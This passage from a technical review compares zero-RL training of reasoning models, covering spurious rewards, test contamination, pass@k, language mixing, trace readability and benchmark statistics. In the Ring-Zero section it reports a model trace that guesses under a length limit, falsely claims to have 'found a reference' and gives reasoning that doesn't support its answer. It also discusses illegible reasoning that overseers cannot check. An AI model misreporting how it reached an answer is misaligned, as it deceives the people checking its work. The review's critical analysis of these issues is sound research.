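That is only a correlation, since the two families differ in many ways. To test whether the habits mattered, the team fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, had written to display chosen behaviours. After this priming, reinforcement learning brought Llama to Qwen's level. When the team instead used control solutions with the reasoning removed or replaced by placeholder text of the same length, Llama stayed at about 30 to 35%, so extra length alone did not help. Priming on solutions with the right habits but wrong answers worked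 as well as priming on correct ones.

Priming is a small cold start, so these runs are not zero RL. In its last experiment, the team put the four behaviours into the pretraining data instead. It selected two sets of documents from a public collection of mathematical web pages, one rich in the behaviours and a control set with almost none. Qwen2.5-32B rewrote both in the same question-thought-answer format, producing 8.3 million tokens for each set. After continued pretraining on the behaviour-rich set, Llama improved about as much as Qwen under reinforcement learning, while the control set helped little. Since Qwen rewrote both sets, its writing style can't explain the difference.

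The team calls the habits necessary for this kind of improvement, but the evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. Countdown rewards trying combinations and checking the result, so backtracking and verification are unusually valuable there. *SimpleRL-Zoo* also found that verification and backtracking became common in Mistral-Small-24B, which had almost never shown them before. A long enough run may be able to reinforce a habit that appears only occasionally in successful responses.

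### Rewards that carry no information

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing abilities, a poor reward might do nearly as well as a good one. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and changed only the reward:

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
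| A common answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular: each response had a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Any non-empty boxed answer | 13.8 |

General-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved when rewarded for wrong answers. Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 models mostly stayed about the same or got worse when rewarded at random or for wrong answers. A researcher who tested a new reward only on Qwen could therefore conclude that a useless reward works.

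The gain from rewarding wrong answers may come from reinforcing much of the same behaviour as rewarding correct ones, since a response that reaches a common wrong answer is still a complete attempt in the expected format.

The effect of random rewards is harder to explain. A coin toss gives every response the same expected reward, so the positive and negative advantages cancel on average and an unclipped update has no preferred direction. The February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping. As in DAPO's analysis, the upper limit has no effect on a high-probability token, but the lower limit still applies. If a token starts at probability 0.85 and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the lower limit is 0.68. Below that, clipping removes the downward pushes but leaves the upward ones, so the net effect favours tokens that were already likely. This requires several updates per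 batch, since clipping has no effect with only one.

Shao and colleagues think this amplifies "code reasoning", the model's habit of writing Python as part of its solution without running it. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses on MATH-500 contained code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. During training with spurious rewards, the share containing code rose above 90%.

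These figures also show that code can't be the whole explanation. They imply a starting accuracy of

$$0.65 \times 60.9 + 0.35 \times 28.0 \approx 49.4\%$$

If every response had switched to code and nothing else had changed, accuracy would have risen by 11.5 points to 60.9%. Training with random rewards raised it by 21.4 points.

The prompt may explain more of the gain from random rewards. That gain of 21.4 points took the model from 49.4% to 70.8%, close to the 69.0% that the untrained model scored with no template in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. The two evaluations differ in their details, but the random reward may mostly have undone the damage from a template that didn't suit the model. Correct rewards brought the model to 78.5%, so they did improve on the best untrained score.

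### Test problems in the pretraining data

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offer another explanation, that Qwen2.5's training data included the benchmark problems. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether the models could reproduce the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
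| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of MATH-500 problems with 40% of each question missing. Its score fell to 2.0% on LiveMathBench, which was released after the model. A model can't work out a problem's missing words and numbers by reasoning, so the text of many MATH-500 problems must have been in the pretraining data.

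AIME 2024 matters most for the large reproductions, because DAPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero and VAPO reported their main results on it. Qwen2.5-7B could complete four of its 30 problems from memory. Those projects used Qwen2.5-32B, which Wu and colleagues did not test. It would probably remember at least as much, since it is larger and was trained on similar data. But memory of a few problems can't account for a rise to 50 or 60%, and it doesn't favour one algorithm over another when both start from the same model.

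To see whether spurious rewards work on problems that no model has seen, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 5-step and 10-step expressions. The answers have many decimal places and are rarely exactly right, so they gave partial credit for close ones:

$$r = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\min\big(|a-b|,\,1\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

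where $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ is the correct one and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With this reward the model improved steadily, and it ended above the best reward the base model had earned in 16 attempts. With random rewards, training was unstable and any gains were small. When the team reversed the correct signal, performance collapsed.

Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, rather than strong mathematical ability, causes the gains from spurious rewards. The arithmetic experiment is too different from MATH-500 to prove this. Long decimal calculations leave little room for choosing a better method, so there may be no useful habit for a random reward to bring out.

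AIME gives a fairer comparison because the 2024 and 2025 contests have the same format. In Shao and colleagues' runs, random and wrong rewards each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points, and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, which was written after the model's training data ended, the rewards other than the correct one produced changes from −0.4 to +4.5 points. That pattern fits contamination, though 10 points on AIME is only three problems.

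Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that spurious rewards can improve a model's accuracy even when it hasn't memorised test problems. They found that clipping with random rewards makes a model's outputs less varied, but that reducing variety is not enough to improve accuracy. They also point out that their training problems don't appear among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, but Wu and colleagues' objection is about the test set.

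*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens instead of problems. The strings appeared either alone or after an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The two conditions produced sharply different results, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The response to random rewards therefore depends on what the prompt leads a model to do, and it isn't unique to Qwen.

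*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes the question as open because the competing studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The explanations are also compatible, since an unsuitable template, a preference for code and remembered problems could all contribute to the same 21 points.

Public pretraining data would make contamination easier to settle. Ai2 publishes the data for its OLMo models, including the base model it trained with zero RL to produce its Olmo 3 RL-Zero models. Anyone can search that data for a test problem, whereas outsiders have to infer what Qwen2.5 was trained on from the text it can reproduce.

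### Does training add solutions or only make them more likely?

Accuracy on a single attempt can't distinguish a model that has learned to solve new problems from one that has become more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ responses is correct. To estimate it, they sample $n \ge k$ responses to a question and count the correct ones, $c$:

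$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{questions}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ responses that contain no correct response. With 2 correct responses out of 32, the estimate of pass@8 is 44%. Substituting the observed success rate of 2/32 for $p$ in $1-(1-p)^8$ gives 40%, and this simpler method underestimates pass@$k$ on average.

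*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares trained models with their base models on mathematics, coding and visual tasks, covering several model families and training algorithms. The trained models solved more problems when allowed few attempts at each (small $k$), but the base models overtook them when allowed many (large $k$).

A two-question test shows how this can happen. Suppose the base model solves the first question 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time, while the trained model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. The trained model has a higher pass@1, 45% compared with 16%. With 100 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves the first question and has an 87% chance of solving the second, so its pass@100 is about 93%, compared with 50% for the trained model.

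The researchers also found that the base models assigned reasonable probabilities to the trained models' reasoning. They concluded that the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, whereas distillation can introduce new reasoning patterns from the teacher model.

One complication for this conclusion is that a language model gives every possible token some probability, so the base model can produce any solution given enough attempts. Suppose training raises the rate of a correct solution from once in 10,000 attempts to once in two. The base model can still match the trained model if it is given 10,000 attempts, but for most purposes the trained model has gained an ability.

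Guessing can also raise pass@k. AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would have a 12% chance of being right at least once in 128 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. This favours the model with more varied answers, which is usually the base model because training tends to reduce entropy. At very large $k$, pass@k is therefore weak evidence of reasoning unless someone also checks the solutions.

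Not every reproduction shows the base model catching up. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, the trained model was 13 to 30 points ahead of its base model for $k$ up to 128. Tang and colleagues found that Ring-Zero's pass@1024 rose during training before levelling off, so training added correct solutions even at 1,024 attempts, at least for a time. Neither result rules out a crossover at larger $k$, and both teams used different models and problems from the original comparison.

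Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, propose that the narrowing comes from supervised fine-tuning. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch and ran GRPO on each saved checkpoint, either directly or after supervised fine-tuning on the same questions. On GSM8K, direct reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32. After fine-tuning, it still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. The team suggests that without fine-tuning, the model has to find its own solutions to the training questions instead of mostly refining ones it has already seen.

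The contrast arises partly because fine-tuning had already raised pass@32 a great deal, which left the later reinforcement learning less to gain. From 10 billion pretraining tokens onwards, the two routes finished with similar pass@32 scores. Zero RL can therefore widen the range of problems a weak base model solves, but the experiment does not show that it ends with a wider range than the usual pipeline. The team also stopped at $k = 32$, which gives a base model little chance to catch up. For the earliest checkpoints, it reports results from favourable random seeds, and in an unfavourable run pass@32 fell even without fine-tuning.

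If Bansal and colleagues are right, Qwen2.5 may be a poor model for studying this question. A base model trained on many questions paired with their answers could respond to reinforcement learning as a fine-tuned model would. That would help explain why base models overtake trained ones in some studies but not in others, though none of these experiments tests this explanation.

### What pretraining has to supply

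Bansal and colleagues also varied the pretraining. On MATH, which is much harder than GSM8K for such a small model, direct reinforcement learning worked less well. A four-billion-parameter model pretrained on the same 50 billion tokens scored higher before and after reinforcement learning but gained no more from it. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the small model's pretraining made its gain much larger. More than a billion of those tokens were solutions to problems in the style of MATH, so the added text also resembled the test.

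Across their checkpoints, a higher pass@k before training generally meant a higher pass@k afterwards. This makes the base model's score a cheap way to predict whether a run is worth starting, but only with a prompt that suits the model. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* has a striking counterexample, in which the team trained three versions of Llama-3.2-3B with R1-Zero's template:

| Pretraining of Llama-3.2-3B | Average before reinforcement learning | Average after |
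|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Plus mathematical web text | 6.0 | 14.8 |
| Plus mathematical web text and joined questions and answers | 0.1 | 20.7 |

The version that scored near zero before reinforcement learning did best after it. The template probably hid what that model had learned, as it did for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Bansal and colleagues avoided much of this problem by including eight solved examples in the prompt when testing their base checkpoints.

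Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue examine how much pretraining reinforcement learning requires more directly in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), where mid-training means a further stage of pretraining on selected data. Bansal and colleagues cite their work for the point that the amount of pretraining needed depends on the model's basic skills and the difficulty of the reinforcement-learning problems. *SimpleRL-Zoo* had encountered the same dependence with Mistral-7B.

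## How readable the outputs were

DeepSeek's main complaint about R1-Zero was that its reasoning was hard to read, and it built R1, with a cold start, partly to fix this. A readable response stays in one language, puts its answer where the instructions ask for it, stops when it has finished, and contains reasoning that a person can follow. A program can check the first three properties, so developers can reward them. It is much harder to measure whether a person can follow the reasoning, and the projects published least about that.

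| Project | Language | Answer format | Stopping | Reasoning a person can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | English and Chinese mixed | Separate reward | Not reported | Poor, according to DeepSeek, but no measurement |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Not reported | Learned from the prompt and a correctness reward | Not reported | Not reported |
| DAPO | Not reported | Not reported | Gibberish and repetition in very long responses | Not reported |
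| SimpleRL-Zoo | Several languages mixed by Mistral-7B | No separate reward | Under 5% of responses cut off for most models | Gibberish from Mistral-7B, no measurement for the rest |
| Magistral | English, Chinese and Russian mixed in early runs | Condition for any reward | Not reported | Mixed outputs still coherent, according to Mistral |
| Ring-Zero | Not reported | Separate reward | Garbled endings under a loose format rule | Preferred by a model judge to four other models |

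Reasoning that mixes languages can still be coherent. In Mistral's early experiments, the model often mixed languages but its reasoning still made sense. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, the small Mistral-7B model wrote mixed-language gibberish.

### How languages get mixed

A correctness reward doesn't depend on which language the model reasons in. GRPO gives every token in a correct response the same positive advantage, so training reinforces a stray Chinese word along with the English derivation around it. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero occasionally mixed languages within a single chain of thought, but doesn't give a rate. It attributes the mixing to the base model, which DeepSeek had pretrained mostly on English and Chinese.

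Mistral-7B wrote gibberish even though its training datasets, GSM8K and MATH, are both in English. The model still solved 75% of GSM8K after training, so the gibberish can't have spoiled every response. It may have appeared mostly in responses that reached the length limit. *SimpleRL-Zoo* doesn't settle whether it did, but its reward gave full credit for a correct answer regardless of what followed it.

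Sampling temperature also affects how often unusual words appear during training. At temperature $T$, the model samples token $v$ with probability

$$p_T(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/T}}$$

Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the model samples an English word 99% of the time and a Chinese word 1% of the time. It would sample the Chinese word 4.5% of the time at a temperature of 1.5, and 0.14% of the time at 0.7. If a response containing the Chinese word reaches the right answer, training makes that word more likely.

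*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes experiments meant to make a model's language drift away from ordinary prose. Raising the training temperature was the most effective method, but the researchers call it somewhat unrealistic, and it worsened both the reasoning and the final outputs. Developers do run into the effect, however. DeepSeek lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.7 for the last stage of R1 because higher values led to incoherent text, and Mistral chose 1.0 for Magistral Small for a similar reason. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero at 1, where the model samples from its own unaltered probabilities, so a raised temperature can't explain that model's language mixing.

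### Rewards for staying in one language

For R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words}}$$

An English chain of 1,000 words that includes 50 Chinese ones receives a language reward of 0.95, which is 0.05 less than a chain entirely in English. A wrong answer lowers the reward by a full point, so correctness usually matters far more. But when the responses in a group differ only in language, GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies the small loss.

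According to DeepSeek, the language reward slightly lowered the model's performance. It kept the reward because people prefer the more readable result.

The model still mixed languages after the cold start and the language reward. Some of the reasoning examples DeepSeek sampled from it were chaotic, and DeepSeek discarded chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. Mixing was common again in the final round of reinforcement learning, especially when the prompts covered several languages. The finished R1 may also reason and reply in English when a user writes in a language other than English or Chinese.

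Mistral used a simpler method to keep each response in the language of its question. It translated 10% of its English problems into French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian. To score a response, it removed formulas and code from the question, the chain of thought and the answer, then ran a fastText classifier, a small program that guesses the language of a text, on each part. If all three labels matched, the response earned a bonus of 0.1.

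This is a coarser test than DeepSeek's word count, since a chain with 5% Chinese words would probably still get the label "English". Yet *Magistral* reports very little switching after the change, and the model could also reason in languages outside the translated set. The system prompt also included an instruction to use the user's language, so the bonus may not be the only cause. Mistral says performance on reasoning tasks held up, but it shows no matching run without the bonus.

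Mistral tested Magistral Medium on translated versions of AIME 2024, with all the reasoning in the language of the question:

| Language | AIME 2024 | Points below English |
|---|---|---|
| English | 73.6 | |
| Spanish | 69.3 | 4.3 |
| French | 68.5 | 5.1 |
| German | 66.8 | 6.8 |
| Italian | 66.7 | 6.9 |
| Russian | 65.0 | 8.6 |
| Chinese | 63.7 | 9.9 |

The losses equal one to three problems on a 30-problem contest. Mistral suggests that restricting the reasoning language may be responsible, but it also reports roughly similar losses in the starting checkpoint, so training doesn't seem to have widened the gap. Still, a model free to reason in English about a French question might have narrowed it. If so, requiring the model to reason in French lowers its accuracy by a few points.

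Magistral Medium's two lowest scores in the table were in Chinese and Russian, both of which had appeared in Mistral's mixed-language outputs. This is some evidence against the idea that models switch to a language because they reason better in it. But the scores come from a model already trained to stay in one language, so they don't rule out a benefit from an occasional foreign word.

### Format, stopping and the final summary

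The other properties that a program can check also had simple fixes, none of which required worked examples. Open-Reasoner-Zero got well-formed answers using only its prompt and a reward for correctness. DAPO's token-level loss reduced the gibberish in overlong responses, and Ring-Zero's rule that a response must end with an end-of-text token stopped the model from rambling after its answer.

Mistral's system prompt instructs the model to follow its draft with a short, self-contained summary that includes all the critical steps. Most users need only the summary. But the reward checks only the summary's format, language and final answer, so the model could receive the full reward for a clear summary of reasoning it didn't use. Anyone who wants to know how the model reached its answer still has to read the draft.

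### Ring-Zero's three measures

Tang and colleagues say that existing reasoning traces (a trace is the text of a chain of thought) usually lack a clear structure, and that zero RL without further measures makes this worse. They defined three measures of quality:

- Comprehensibility is how easily a reader can follow the reasoning. A language model reads one problem and two models' traces, then picks the more comprehensible one or declares a tie.
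- Reproducibility is how well a weaker model can learn from the traces. The team fine-tunes a smaller model on them and measures its accuracy.
- Efficiency is the average number of tokens in correct traces.

To assess comprehensibility, the team compared Ring-Zero's traces with those of GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6, MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen3.5-397B on the 90 problems of AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026. They prompted the judge to consider whether a trace was logically coherent, gave explicit reasons for each step and avoided invented claims, and to ignore its length and whether its final answer was right. They shuffled the order of the two traces to avoid favouring the first or second. Ring-Zero clearly won all four comparisons.

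To test reproducibility, the team trained Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 100,000 examples from Ring-Zero. They scored 78.4 and 74.5, compared with 72.6 and 70.0 for the versions DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples from R1. This is a good result for distillation but little evidence of readability, because Ring-Zero is much better at math than R1, and a stronger teacher can produce better students even if its writing is no clearer. A quarter of DeepSeek's examples were also unrelated to reasoning.

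On the AIME problems that all five models solved, Ring-Zero used 6,368 tokens on average, less than half as many as any of the others. Short traces take less compute to generate and less time to read, but a model can also shorten them by leaving out steps that a reader needs.

It is also unclear how much zero RL contributed to these results, because Tang and colleagues don't say which training stage the tested model came from. If it had been through self-distillation, the judge assessed a model already trained to imitate selected and edited reasoning.

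### Why the model judge is weak evidence about people

Tang and colleagues conclude that human readers find Ring-Zero's reasoning easier to follow, but a language model did the judging and no human readers took part. The team doesn't name the model or report checking its judgments against people's. A person reading 30,000 tokens of dense algebra struggles mainly with tiredness and losing their place, which don't affect a language model. The model may also favour headings and numbered steps that make a trace look organised, whether or not the argument is coherent.

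The number of problems is a smaller concern. If Ring-Zero had won 80% of 90 comparisons, the margin of error from the choice of problems would be about 8 points either way, too small to overturn the result. But all 90 problems come from one contest and have short numerical answers, so they don't show how well the model would explain a proof, a program or a scientific judgement. The comparison also leaves out R1-Zero, R1 and any version of Ring-Zero with a different warm-up, so it can't show what a cold start would have changed.

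Developers disagree about what a readable trace looks like. Tang and colleagues treat explicit step headings as a strength. They report that the trillion-parameter model produced them without a special reward, although the smaller model had needed one. DeepSeek wanted R1's reasoning on general requests to read smoothly, so it asked for short paragraphs in a conversational tone and avoided such formatting.

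### What the printed traces look like

A trace's structure can mislead readers, as in one example that Tang and colleagues present as a showcase. The problem, from HMMT February 2026, reduces to ordering eight blocks of integers to get the smallest total. The model writes that blocks that belong to more of the problem's sets should come first. By that rule, block 5, which belongs to six sets, should come before block 2, which belongs to four. But the model lists 2 before 5 and still gets the correct total, 499.

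Following the stated rule would give 518. The order in the trace is right, but the actual reason is that smaller blocks should come first. Every step has a clear heading and the final answer earns full reward, but the explanation doesn't support the answer. A correctness reward can't detect this, and a judge could easily miss it.

Other traces are informal. The model writes "brain fart" or "shit" to flag a possible mistake, "nailed it" to express satisfaction, and "jk" after a joke. In one trace it writes "wing it", which lets the reader know that the next step is a guess. Tang and colleagues suppose that this language comes from internet forums in the pretraining data. A company might not want customers to see it, but it doesn't make the reasoning harder to follow.

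A more serious problem is that the model can guess when it nears the limit on response length. One question asks how many triangles there are in a 10-by-10 grid with one diagonal drawn. After some work, the model mentions the time it has spent, makes what it calls an educated guess and answers 20. The correct answer is 110. Each triangle needs one horizontal line, one vertical line and the diagonal, and 110 of the 121 combinations enclose an area. The reward encourages such guesses, since a complete response in the right format earns at least 1 and a truncated one earns nothing.

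In the same response, the model supports its guess by writing that it "found a reference to a similar problem". Nothing in the paper suggests that it could look anything up. The sentence is readable, but it misdescribes where the answer came from, which makes the trace less useful for checking the model's work.

### Independent tests and their pitfalls

The LessWrong post *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, by nostalgebraist, repeated an earlier legibility test of R1, the model with the cold start. R1 answered 100 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond three times each, without the answer choices. GPT-4o scored each chain of thought for illegibility, with higher scores for text that was harder to read. The average was 2.28, a third of the responses scored 3 or more, and none scored above 5. Nostalgebraist looked through the results and found no chain of thought that was illegible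 in any meaningful sense.

The earlier run had used the same code but accessed R1 through a different hosting company. It had produced much more gibberish and fewer correct answers. The writer attributes this to that company serving a damaged version of the model, which fits both differences. Researchers comparing R1-Zero with R1 should therefore check that both models reach their expected accuracy before judging their prose, because a hosting fault could look like an effect of the training.

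The person who ran the earlier test accepted the criticism in a comment, but added that GPT-4o may have given some legible reasoning a high illegibility score because it was difficult. If so, this kind of judge could penalise a model for working on harder material. They also said that illegible reasoning might help a model reach the right answer, even if legible reasoning would help more. In that case, a human overseer couldn't check some of the reasoning that contributed to the answer.

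Outputs can also be judged by how readable they are to other models. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) study whether weaker models can follow a strong model's traces, for example when a cheap model monitors an expensive one. Ring-Zero's distillation test measures something similar. Readability to models is a reasonable goal for systems made of several models, but it differs from readability to people, because a model might learn from terse or multilingual text that most people would give up on.

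### Is a cold start needed for readability?

For language, format and stopping, the evidence favours simpler methods than a cold start. Mistral kept its models in one language with translated problems, an instruction in the prompt and a small bonus. DeepSeek used a cold start and still needed a language reward and a filter. A cold start therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping a model in one language. The main weakness in this argument is that Magistral Medium began as an instruction-tuned model, which had already learned to reply in the user's language. A base model might need a larger bonus or more translated problems. DeepSeek's language reward, based on the share of words in the target language, could be added to a run like R1-Zero without any other change, but DeepSeek reports it only for R1.

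Whether people can follow the reasoning is still an open question. A cold start is the most direct way to set a style, because the developer can show the model exactly the kind of prose to write. People edited R1's examples, and the legibility test of R1 is consistent with those examples having worked, but the test didn't include R1-Zero for comparison. Ring-Zero suggests that a very large model can develop an organised style with little or no human-written reasoning, though its traces show that organisation alone doesn't make reasoning easy to follow.

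A better experiment would train one base model twice, with and without a cold start, using the same language, format and stopping rewards. Mathematicians who didn't know which model wrote which trace could then look for the first mistake in each. How often they found it and how long they took would measure readability more directly than which trace they preferred.

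## Published scores side by side

DeepSeek, StepFun, ByteDance and the SimpleRL-Zoo team all applied zero RL to the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek also fine-tuned that model on R1's responses, which allows a comparison between zero RL and training on worked examples from a strong model.

| Model trained from Qwen2.5-32B | Training | AIME 2024 | Samples per question | Temperature | Top-p |
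|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zoo-32B | Zero RL | 27.2 | 32 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B | Zero RL | 47.0 | 64 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Zero RL | 48.1 | 16 | Not stated | Not stated |
| DAPO | Zero RL | 50 | 32 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| VAPO | Zero RL | 60.4 | 32 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on R1's responses | 72.6 | 64 | 0.6 | 0.95 |

(The settings in DeepSeek's two rows are its usual ones for AIME.)

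Yu and colleagues and *VAPO* report only AIME 2024. The other three zero-RL models also have scores on MATH-500 and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Zero-RL model | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zoo-32B | 82.4 | 49.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 92.2 | 55.5 |

Each team tested its own model, and the test conditions differed. DAPO, VAPO and SimpleRL-Zoo all used a temperature of 1.0, but DAPO and VAPO used a top-p of 0.7 and SimpleRL-Zoo used 0.95, which made its sampling more random. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. If the candidates for the next token have probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.17 and 0.03, a top-p of 0.95 keeps the first three, while a top-p of 0.7 keeps only the first two and rescales them to 0.69 and 0.31.

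Using the same evaluation settings for every model might not be fair either. In tests on Qwen2.5-0.5B, *SimpleRL-Zoo* found that models trained at higher temperatures also needed higher temperatures at evaluation, and that greedy decoding often made their output repetitive.

Differences in how teams evaluate a model can change its score by much more than the gaps in the table. On MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, Qwen2.5-32B before RL scored 83.3 in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* and 62.7 in *SimpleRL-Zoo*. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so chance can't explain a difference of 21 points. The trained models scored 84.9 and 82.5, so the measured gain from zero RL was 1.6 points in the first paper and 19.8 in the second. The base model probably scored lower in *SimpleRL-Zoo* because it gave answers in an unusable form, as Mistral-Small-24B did.

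### What a gap of a few points means

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and another 30 of the same general difficulty would have given each model a somewhat different score. Let $p_i$ be a model's chance of solving problem $i$, and let $\mu$ and $V$ be the mean and variance of these chances. With $n$ problems and $k$ samples per problem, the standard error of the score is given by

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left[V + \frac{\mu(1-\mu)-V}{k}\right]$$

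The first term comes from the choice of problems and the second from the randomness of the samples. More samples shrink only the second.

At 50% accuracy, $V$ is largest when the model always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half. Then $V = 0.25$, and the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/30} \approx 0.091$, or 9.1 points, however many samples the team draws. If the chances are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, $V = 1/12$, and the choice of problems contributes 5.3 points. Sampling noise contributes another 7.5 points with one sample per problem but only 1.3 with 32. (The two combine as the root of the sum of squares, so the total with 32 samples is 5.4.)

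Scores from single runs are unreliable. SimpleRL-Zoo-32B solved 11 of the benchmark's 30 problems in one run, for a score of 36.7, but averaged 27.2 over 32 runs.

Comparing two models on the same problems is somewhat more precise, because a hard problem lowers both scores. What matters then is how much the difference between the two models varies from problem to problem. If this difference has a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the gap is $0.3/\sqrt{30} \approx 0.055$, or 5.5 points. Nobody can calculate the real value from the published averages, since that requires each model's results on each problem. But 5.5 is a reasonable guide:

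| Comparison on AIME 2024 | Gap in points | Gap in problems | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero over DeepSeek's zero-RL model | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| DAPO over DeepSeek's zero-RL model | 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| VAPO over DAPO | 10.4 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| R1-Distill over VAPO | 12.2 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek's zero-RL model over SimpleRL-Zoo | 19.8 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| R1-Distill over DeepSeek's zero-RL model | 25.6 | 7.7 | 4.7 |

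The first two gaps are too small to rank the models. VAPO's lead over DAPO is probably real, especially since three VAPO runs all peaked at 60 to 61, but 30 problems are too few to establish it firmly. These estimates also leave out variation between training runs and the upward bias from reporting the best checkpoint.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* describes its results as superior to DeepSeek's on all three shared benchmarks. It leads by 0.6 points on MATH-500 and 0.5 points on GPQA Diamond. The standard error of each score can be as high as 1.2 points on MATH-500, which has 500 questions, and 3.5 points on GPQA Diamond, which has 198. The results therefore show that an open project matched DeepSeek's smaller run, as a reproduction needs to, but not that it did better.

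Testing models on newer problems would also help rule out memorisation of the test. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B scored 36.0 on AIME 2025, 12 points below its 2024 score, but other companies' models dropped by similar amounts, so the 2025 contest may have been harder.

### Counting steps, responses and compute

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* claims to have needed a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps, and *DAPO* claims to have needed half. *VAPO* reports matching DAPO's score with 60% of DAPO's steps. "Step" doesn't mean the same thing in all of these claims.

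A step in Open-Reasoner-Zero is one policy update on a full round of 8,192 responses, whereas DAPO makes 16 updates per round and counts each one. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the same arrangement for the large R1-Zero run, where each step is one update on 512 responses. If DeepSeek's 32B run used the same batch size, the totals are roughly as follows:

| Run | Policy updates | Responses per update | Rounds of sampling | Responses trained on |
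|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 32B run | 10,000 | 512 (assumed) | 625 | 5.1 million |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 1,200 | 8,192 | 1,200 | 9.8 million |
| DAPO | 5,000 | 512 | 313 | 2.6 million |
| VAPO | 5,000 | 512 | 313 | 2.6 million |

(DeepSeek reported more than 10,000 steps for its run. DAPO's total is half of 10,000, following the claim in its paper.)

On these figures, Open-Reasoner-Zero made about an eighth as many updates as DeepSeek but used almost twice as many responses and twice as many rounds of sampling. Its claim is correct for the number of updates but misleading about the compute used. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, so training should need fewer updates.

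The value model adds further computation. As a rule of thumb, generating or reading a token takes about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. GRPO without a KL penalty therefore needs about 8 operations per parameter for each response token. PPO with a value model of the same size needs about 16, because it also runs and trains the value model. If responses were equally long in both runs, Open-Reasoner-Zero used three to four times as much arithmetic as DeepSeek, depending on whether DeepSeek also ran a reference model.

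DAPO's claim holds up better because its updates were probably the same size as DeepSeek's. The table leaves out the responses that dynamic sampling discards. If DAPO discarded 40% on average, it sampled about 4.3 million responses in total, still fewer than DeepSeek's 5.1 million. It would have sampled as many as DeepSeek only if it discarded half. VAPO discards none, but it has to train a value model.

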